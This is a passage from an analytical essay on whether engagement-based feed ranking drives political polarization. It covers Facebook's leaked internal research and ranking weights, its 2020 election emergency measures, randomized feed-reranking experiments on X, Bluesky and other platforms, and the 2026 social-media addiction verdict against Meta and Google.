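Uribe left Facebook within the year because, he said, executives were too concerned with how integrity changes would affect American politics. He agreed that proposals like his hurt American conservatives more, but said the opposite was true in other countries. In September 2018 managers told the news feed staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". Common Ground disbanded. Cox, who had lost most of the disputes over these projects, left several months later after a disagreement about private messaging.

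Rosen replied that the Journal had focused on "a couple of isolated initiatives" that Facebook rejected while ignoring dozens of changes its research had informed. He was partly right. The Journal had to correct its podcast about the story, *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), which had wrongly said that executives took no steps against polarization. But Horwitz and Seetharaman had reported some of these steps, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. Rosen also wrote that "online discourse is an extension of society and ours is highly polarized", but added that it was Facebook's job to reduce the effect of polarization on people's experience of its products.

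### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook introduced the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric in a ranking change that Clegg cites in his essay. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, but internal documents describe a second motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video.

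Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful and combined the answers with the company's own experiments. They settled on these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
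| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had roughly five or more different words. (Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different figure for event replies.) The system then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

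These weights could reverse the ranking of two posts, as an invented example shows. For every 1,000 people who see a cousin's wedding photograph, the system predicts 120 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments. For a post accusing the town council of corruption, it predicts 40 likes, 60 "angry" reactions and 6 significant comments. All these interactions are between friends, so they count in full. If every interaction were worth one point, the photograph would score 145 and the accusation 106. Under the 2018 weights, the photograph scores 120 + 100 + 150 = 370 and the accusation scores 40 + 300 + 180 = 520, so the accusation ranks higher.

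If strangers made all the responses to the accusation, the 0.3 multiplier would cut the accusation's score to 156, and the photograph would still rank higher. Facebook could therefore truthfully say that the formula favored friends and family. But friends argue about politics too, and Facebook acknowledged in its October 2021 memo that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

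Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In a November 2019 note quoted by Metz, staff concluded that the change had increased revenue, and even the time people spent on their feeds, over 2018 as a whole. This conclusion makes it harder to accept Clegg's later description of the change as a costly act of conscience.

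By autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, was complaining to a Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded division. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that white people are guilty of saying, had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticizing the site for publishing it. Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the algorithm, but Facebook's staff checked his claim. In a memo that November, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a controversial subject attracts both, but publishers seeking traffic still had a reason to choose controversial subjects.

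Political parties told Facebook something similar. In an April 2019 report, two of its researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have an incentive to blame someone else for their own negative campaigns, and these are their estimates, not counts of posts. The same report records similar complaints from Taiwan and India, so the grievance was not confined to Poland and Spain. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The conflict may explain much of that increase.

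Facebook's researchers found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. One part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the system expected people further along a chain of reshares to share it or comment on it. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

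Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg had reason to be cautious, since people may leave if they dislike a change. But the concern she reported was a drop in MSI, Facebook's measure of engagement, and staff were worried about that measure.

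Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." This is surely true, but the researchers' tests of reshares were about how much Facebook could reduce the harm, not how much of it Facebook had caused.

### The angry reaction

The clearest example of this power in Haugen's documents is the weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The company said publicly that reactions counted "a little more than likes". In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

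Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Washington Post's account because the engineers had to choose weights for five new emojis at once and did not single out anger. The Post's own figures support this objection. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at equal weights love earned about 25 times as many points as anger. But the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst posts, where their weight could matter a great deal even though it mattered little overall.

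Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed cutting some reactions, including "angry", to the value of a like or to nothing. Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. Merrill and Oremus don't say who made the decision, but they quote an employee who wrote that "the voice of caution" had won because the company did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Public relations had some influence on the September change. In a July 2020 proposal, staff wrote that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

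In the example of the wedding and the town council, cutting the weight of each reaction to one and a half likes narrows the gap, but the accusation still scores higher, 310 to 300. With "angry" worth zero, "love" worth two and a comment still worth 30 points, the photograph scores higher, 310 to 220.

After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. The feared drop in their activity on Facebook didn't happen. This fits the definition of a design lever almost exactly, although Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the reductions were. Facebook also made other changes around the same time, such as ignoring comments of a single character, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of the reductions. Still, the company could have tried it in 2019, when its staff first proposed it.

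### The break glass measures

For the 2020 presidential election, Facebook prepared emergency changes that staff called "break the glass" measures. They included 63 changes to the news feed, according to a letter by five social scientists that Jackson describes. The public knows details of only 12, from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol.

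Several of these measures reduced the reach of posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that they were hate speech or incitement. A post rated 70% likely to be harmful in this way lost 70% of its distribution. The method worked well, according to internal messages, but Facebook had to act on low-confidence predictions to catch most of the harmful posts. Executives hesitated and then gradually agreed. Other measures demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud or posts from publishers with low quality ratings. Facebook also restricted live video and automatically removed some posts on weaker evidence than usual.

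These measures affected many people who had broken no rules. In its October 2021 memo, Facebook called them "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing a whole town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood. That is a good reason not to keep the harshest measures forever, but a less convincing reason to drop those that only removed an unusual boost. For example, a live video could count for up to 600 times as much as an ordinary post until Facebook capped the figure at 60 after the riot.

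Facebook ended the voter-fraud keyword measure on 30 November, just over three weeks after major news organizations called the election for Joe Biden, while Donald Trump was still disputing the result. It ended the demotions for likely hate speech and incitement in early December. As many as 22 measures were off at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* reports that these measures included group restrictions, such as freezing comments on some posts and stopping groups from adopting names that denied the election result. On 6 January 2021, as rioters entered the Capitol, users reported posts that incited violence at about seven times the previous week's rate. Facebook then switched many of the measures back on.

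Haugen says Facebook turned off its 2020 election measures "to prioritize growth over safety". Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, says the company did so gradually, as warning signs such as user reports returned to normal, and kept many in place through the inauguration. Neither account covers every measure. Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some of its changes to groups after an internal study found a high trade-off between groups' growth and reducing harm, which supports Haugen's account of those changes. The reasons and dates for most of the other measures are not public.

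Facebook's internal review of Stop the Steal, the movement that claimed Trump had won the 2020 election, suggests another explanation. "Early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network," the review said, according to Fortune (2021). Moderators judged posts and groups one at a time, and many broke no rule on their own. If the review was right, the warning signs that Rosen mentions could have returned to normal while the movement kept growing.

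Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one item in a long list of precautions. Like Zuckerberg, he held the rioters and those who incited them responsible, and they do bear the main responsibility. Nobody can tell from the dates whether the riot would have been smaller if Facebook had kept the measures on, since the riot's organizers also had other platforms and the president's support. But Facebook restored the measures within hours or days of the attack, so its managers presumably expected them to reduce some harm.

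### Reading leaked documents

Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and said that some of the ideas researchers raise would do more harm than good. Leaked papers do favor stories of rejected warnings, because Haugen chose which files to copy, reporters chose which to describe, and a proposal that failed in testing for good reasons is less newsworthy. An employee who writes a slide to win support for a project also has a reason to describe the problem in strong terms. But Facebook held the test results that would have settled many of these disputes, and could have published them to show that the rejected proposals were bad.

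Employees also disagreed about the angry reaction. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that anger people may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Reducing anger on the site would not always have been an improvement.

The research also focused mostly on what people saw and did, such as which groups they joined and how much misinformation reached them, and much less on how their feelings toward political opponents changed. When the parties' complaints circulated inside Facebook, one employee commented that the change had polarized their mother, which may well be true but is one person's impression. Measuring the effect would have required a randomized test that asked users, over months, how they felt about the other party.

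## How much do feed algorithms polarize people in experiments?

Academic researchers have since run the kind of randomized tests that Facebook's staff mostly lacked. They reordered feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and Bluesky and asked people how they felt about the other party. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed those feelings by about two points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a platform's algorithm with a chronological feed did not measurably change them. So Zuckerberg and Clegg were right that the evidence is mixed, but much of the difference in results comes from differences in what each team changed.

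### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025), a pre-registered audit of Twitter, found that the engagement-based feed showed people more emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side than a chronological feed would have. Users said these posts made them feel worse. If platforms simply held up a mirror to society, as Clegg wrote, the two feeds would have contained roughly the same mix of posts.

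*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the first 100 posts that hundreds of American users would have seen in each of X's two feeds in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it. News organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27% compared with about 22%. The algorithmic feed boosted conservative posts slightly more than liberal ones.

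Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University could control the ranking completely. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the team randomly gave 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds. One was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do. The third, called "diversified extremity", limited toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters, and favored constructive posts. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

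People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, though they did not post, like or share differently. Perceived hostility differs from affective polarization, since a Democrat may decide that everyone around her hates Republicans without hating them any more herself.

Brady's third feed resembles Sparing Sharing, the Facebook proposal that Zuckerberg cut by 80%, because both limit the influence of the most active accounts. After the election, people using the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people using the engagement feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, and because the third feed combined several changes, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from limiting those accounts.

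Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, made a much larger claim about X in August 2026. He said that the part of the formula that predicts replies had contributed most to users seeing "ragebait", because angry replies pushed such posts up. According to 404 Media (2026), Bier said the company gave predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. He has an interest in presenting the fix as a success, but his account of the cause is easier to believe because it closely matches what Facebook's staff had learned about comments years earlier.

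### Moving hostile posts on X

The strongest evidence that such posts change how people feel comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a browser extension, so they did not have to ask X for permission. The extension caught the posts that X was about to show, sent them to the researchers' server and returned them in a new order. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

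A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed anything, about a tenth of the posts participants saw met that standard.

The 1,256 people who finished the study were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had feeds with at least 5% political content. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's side, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed kept its original order. The study ran for three days to establish a baseline, then for seven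 with the altered feeds. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*. People in the first experiment still reached the hostile posts if they scrolled far enough.

At the end, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) on the usual thermometer from 0 to 100. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The data therefore fit anything from a barely noticeable effect to one of four or five points. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions. Short surveys inside the feed also found about five points less anger among people who saw fewer hostile posts and about five points more among people who saw extra ones, but no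 significant difference in emotions remained in the final survey.

The two effects are about the same size, although the first experiment changed feeds much more than the second. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 posts a day, while the second increased it by 23%, or about four. Adding a few attacks on the other party may affect polarization as much as removing many. The true effects may also differ, with the samples too small to show it.

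The researchers equate their results to about three years of change in American affective polarization. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean that feeds caused three years' worth of the national trend. They measured the shift the day after a week of treatment, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release from the publisher of *Science*, that nobody knows whether the shift persists.

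Accounts also differ on how the change would affect engagement on X. The preprint found no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, though the differences pointed toward lower engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes. The published result deserves more weight, so X probably would lose a little engagement. Accepting a loss of that size would be an ordinary business decision, like the ones Facebook made when it changed its weights.

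A harder objection concerns who decides what counts as hostile. Two of the eight attitudes are support for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation of politicized facts, and partisans disagree fiercely about what counts as either. Piccardi and colleagues report that the language model matched trained annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other. This agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but partisans could still dispute them, so Kaplan's complaint about paternalism has some force.

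### Five new feeds for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the browser method from a week on one website to Facebook, Reddit and X together, running from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking designs, chose three entries and added two designs of their own. The final sample had 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

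Two of the designs ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked posts with insults and outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted people in both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, which made up as much as 15% of the feed.

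On average, the five new feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average). The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is about 3% of the average gap among Democrats in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which was 53.4 points.

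Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point effect with the 2.1 points from the X experiment and suggest that the finding may be replicable. But the X figure is only the change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points also include some cooling toward people's own party, so warmth toward opponents rose by less than 1.5 points. A smaller effect would not be surprising, because most of the five designs did not target hostile posts, and people could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones.

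The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The team tested ten main outcomes, and the polarization result passed the conventional 5% threshold but not the stricter 1% one. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one outcome passing the 5% threshold. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the effect small and reports that the team found no effect using weekly questions inside the feed, whereas the X experiment found its largest shift with such questions. But all five designs moved polarization in the same direction, and the researchers had chosen the index and the pooling method in advance, so a small real effect seems more likely than none.

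Tested separately, only two designs significantly reduced the index, each by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. One added news, and the other both favored constructive posts and pushed down insults. Favoring constructive posts alone did not significantly reduce the index, although the data can't reliably distinguish its effect from that of the combined design.

People with the new feeds spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly among people given the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes. So a less polarizing feed may also be less pleasant, which a company can reasonably consider. The researchers found no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

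### Why turning the algorithm off did little

The main evidence on the companies' side comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, removed most reshared posts, or took out political advertisements. Stray and colleagues summarize the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarization. Gauthier and colleagues note that the chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. It didn't change how they felt about the other party.

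These results are strong because Meta's cooperation let the researchers change the real feed, on phones as well as computers, without a browser extension. They count against the popular idea that people hate their opponents because an algorithm keeps them from seeing other views. Andrew Guess, who led two of the experiments, also co-authored the six-month study, so the positive and null findings don't come from rival groups of researchers.

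However, the comparison feed may not have been Facebook's usual one. Some of Facebook's "break the glass" measures were in force around the same election. If they applied to participants with the standard feed, the researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm, and the null result would be weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook runs in normal times. Gauthier and colleagues raise the general problem that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

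But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization, in a summer with no national election. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it and turning it on for people who weren't.

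Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political views, which matches the Meta result, but turning it on moved people toward conservative positions. Compared with those who remained on the chronological feed, people switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A combined index of their policy views moved by 0.12 standard deviations. That is more than four times the pooled effect in the six-month study, though the two studies measured different kinds of outcomes.

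Switching the algorithm on seems to have a different effect from switching it off because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people newly exposed to it posts by conservative activists, and some of them began to follow those accounts. People who go back to the chronological feed still follow those accounts, so they keep seeing their posts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

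If this is right, an experiment that turns an algorithm off can miss most of the algorithm's effects. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the opinion shift. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated than the others, and may also have differed in unmeasured ways. The group that shows the effect is also fairly small, about 1,200 people, and the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

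Deactivation studies take away posts from the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm's ranking. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why such studies sometimes find political effects when experiments with chronological feeds find none. In the 2018 study that Clegg cited, the clear fall in polarization was in views on issues. In a later experiment around the 2020 election, people who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Neither result shows that leaving a platform makes people like their political opponents more.

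The null result for affective polarization on X also has a margin of error. The effect of turning the algorithm on, calculated from the published estimate and its p-value, probably lies between a reduction of about 0.04 standard deviations and an increase of about 0.03. That range just includes 0.027, the effect found in the six-month study, although the X measure also includes partisanship and so isn't identical to that study's index. The data rule out a large increase in hostility within seven weeks of switching to X's algorithm, but not a slight one.

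### Simulations of whole platforms

Each of these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people among many millions, whereas a simulation lets researchers alter every feed at once. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) describes a minimal platform whose users were all agents run by language models, each with its own persona. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. They sorted themselves into echo chambers by following agents like themselves, a small elite attracted most of the attention, and politically extreme agents had outsized influence. These patterns emerged before the researchers tested any of their six reforms, which ranged from "bridging" algorithms to hiding engagement metrics.

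That supports Clegg's point, made about messaging apps, that division can arise without an elaborate ranking system. On a real platform, some of the pattern would presumably remain if the ranking changed, because people would still choose whom to follow.

But language models learn to imitate people from text, and some of that text was probably written for engagement-based feeds. The agents may have brought habits from those feeds into a simulation that was meant to have no ranking. The simulation also measured who followed and heard whom, rather than how much the agents disliked each other.

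It is unclear how far such agents can be trusted, and the checks so far are encouraging but limited. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, describes a simulation with 13,835 agents that tested ways to get people to engage with verified news. Moving news to prominent positions in the feed worked best. Another method, adding more news, had an effect in the same direction as in a similar study of human users, and of a similar size for the amount of news added. Predicting whether someone will click on a news story is probably much easier than predicting whether they will come to hate the other party.

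Experiments with people have tested the feedback between ranking and behavior more directly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a personalized ranking that rewarded engagement increased polarization in what audiences consumed and drew them toward more extreme items. Small effects could plausibly build up this way, though the experiment was not run on a live platform.

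### Reconciling the results

Engagement-based ranking shows people more hostile political posts, and seeing more of those posts makes people slightly colder toward the other party. Both claims can be true even though the Meta and X experiments found no warming from turning the ranking off.

Part of the reason is the size of the change in what people see. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to remove about nine tenths of hostile posts, and warmth rose by only two points. A chronological feed still contains plenty of hostile posts, because people follow accounts that write them. On X in 2023, about 47% of posts in the chronological feed were political, compared with 50% in the algorithmic feed. If switching feeds changes exposure by a fraction as much as the extension did, the expected effect on warmth is a fraction of two points, which most experiments would not detect.

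The outcomes differ too. Gauthier and colleagues found a clear change in opinions about current issues but none in feelings about the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues shift quickly, while party identity may take far longer to change than an experiment of several weeks. Platforms also differ. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about Facebook may not hold for TikTok, and findings about the Twitter of four years ago may not hold for X.

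The most important limit is that all these experiments changed feeds one person at a time. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a user's average hostility when her own feed is *a* and everyone else's feed is *b*, with 0 for the current feed and 1 for the redesigned one. The experiments estimate

$$Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$$

whereas a company that launches the new feed for everybody causes

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$$

The difference between the two is *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0), the effect on her of everyone else's feed changing. It could be large. The Polish party that blamed Facebook's algorithm for its negative posts was in effect saying that it responded to what the whole network rewarded. Politicians have no reason to write differently because 1,256 people have a calmer feed, but if all of a country's users had one, attacks would reach fewer people and some politicians might write fewer of them.

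Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to reduce polarization further, and cite evidence that less polarized users go on to share less polarizing posts. This prediction seems more likely than not to be right, but publishers and campaigns might learn to write attacks that the classifier doesn't recognize, and some users might move to a rival that still shows them the old mix.

Even the second formula would not give the companies' share of the blame. That would require comparing today's America with an America that never had engagement-based feeds, over some twenty years, and no such country exists. The available figures give the executives some support. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, or about 24 points in total. Facebook opened in 2004, about halfway through that period. The 1.5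 points that the new feeds removed are about 6% of the rise.

That 6% comes from comparing a normal feed with an improved one, among people who had already spent years on these platforms. It leaves out any effects the platforms had on politicians, journalists and people who never log in. The share that feeds caused could therefore be smaller than 6% or several times larger. Stray and colleagues say that changing algorithms alone will not solve polarization, which is close to what Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021.

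The experiments are more informative about whether a company can reduce the harm. A handful of academics used a browser extension to make people measurably less hostile to the other party, without the platforms' help and only on computers. The platforms could make the same changes for every user, including on phones, and keep them running. Those changes are design levers by the definition used here, though weak ones as far as anyone has measured. Only the companies can launch such a change in a few randomly chosen regions at a time and survey people there for a year or two, which would capture many of the wider effects that the experiments miss.

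## What did the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health reveal?

Facebook's research on polarization mostly recorded what people saw and clicked. To study mental health, the company went further, asking teenagers how Instagram made them feel and running an experiment in which people gave up Facebook for a week. The public learned of this work from the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and later from lawsuits that young people, school districts and states brought against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat.

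### Meta's research on well-being

The Journal's 2021 articles were based on the documents Frances Haugen had copied. Their most quoted figure was that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that some of the research drew on as few as 40 teenagers. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

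Facebook was right about the first point, since the figure is easy to misread as a third of all girls. But its claim about the other 11 problems relies on the same kind of self-report. A girl can report that she feels worse after scrolling, but she can't observe how she would have felt that month without the app. This weakens her answer equally as evidence of harm or of benefit. And an app that comforts most lonely teenagers may still harm a minority with eating disorders.

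In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment to test how deactivating Facebook affected people. Those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. These findings come from internal documents that lawyers for school districts cited in a November 2025 court filing, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes.

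The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the result, and that it later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They quote one employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The underlying documents are not public, and the lawyers chose the quotations to help win their case.

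According to the filing, Meta explained internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Psychologists call this an expectation effect. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for her may report feeling better after quitting because she expects to. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a sugar pill, but people know when they have quit Facebook. This is a real weakness in every deactivation study that relies on questionnaires.

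Still, Meta was better able than anyone else to work around this problem. It could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no change also improved. It could also have reduced notifications or hidden like counts for a random group of users without telling them why, as it does in ordinary product tests. A flawed pilot with a worrying result is normally a reason to run a better study. Neither side, as reported, mentioned such a study.

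Meta's alleged statement to Congress is harder to judge, because Congress was asking about teenage girls and the passage quoted from the documents concerns people who left Facebook for a week. Meta's answer could have been literally true and still have omitted its most relevant experiment.

### Suing over design

Section 230, which shields companies from liability for what their users post, kept many earlier complaints about social media from reaching trial. Lawyers for the young plaintiffs got around it by suing over the design of the apps. They argued that infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters made Instagram and YouTube a "digital casino" (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

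Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of dieting videos. If her lawyers sue over the videos, the company can reply that other people made them. But the company itself made the autoplay feature that kept starting the next video and the alerts that woke her at two in the morning. Her lawyers could complain about the sleep she lost to these features whatever the videos showed.

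Meta and Google argued that the distinction between design and content doesn't hold. After losing the first trial, they asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's right to carry lawful speech. She refused in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that she reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content.

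The distinction is harder to apply to ranking, because a feed is made up of other people's speech and putting one post above another is a good part of what an editor does. In a separate case in New Mexico, a judge who found against Meta on nearly everything else declined to order changes to its algorithm. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) explains that such an order would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

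So a lawsuit over design works best against features that have little to do with what posts say, and worst against the ranking weights that Facebook's researchers wanted to change. Someone who sued because the 2018 ranking formula had made her country angrier would probably lose on this point before the court considered the evidence.

### The first verdict

The plaintiff in the first trial was Kaley, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, whom the court called K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 (11, according to KIOS). She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received, and that she withdrew from her family and friends as her use grew. Her case was a bellwether trial, a test case chosen from many similar ones, and was tied to about 2,000 other lawsuits.

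The companies argued that a troubled life has many causes. Besides the difficulties at home and school, their lawyers pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse, and noted that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. This was strong evidence that Instagram and YouTube were not the whole explanation.

But the jurors did not have to find that they were. The court asked whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her struggles, and whether the apps' defective design caused her distress. A cause can be a substantial factor without being the only or main one. If abuse at home caused most of the harm and the apps made it considerably worse, the companies could still be liable. The many-causes argument therefore helps a defendant only if it shows that the product's contribution was trivial. In public debate, executives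 had for years treated any other large cause as enough to clear their companies.

Kaley's lawyers also showed the jury internal Meta documents. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, though Meta's rules require users to be at least 13. Mark Zuckerberg testified that the age rule is hard to enforce because many people lie about their age. He also asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, which is a weak reply to a claim of addiction. The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted children's attention. The jury had to rely on Kaley, her therapists and the expert witnesses to decide whether that attention harmed them.

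On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. CBS News reports that the jurors told the judge at one point that they were struggling to agree about one of the defendants, and that the final decision was by majority. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after deciding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud".

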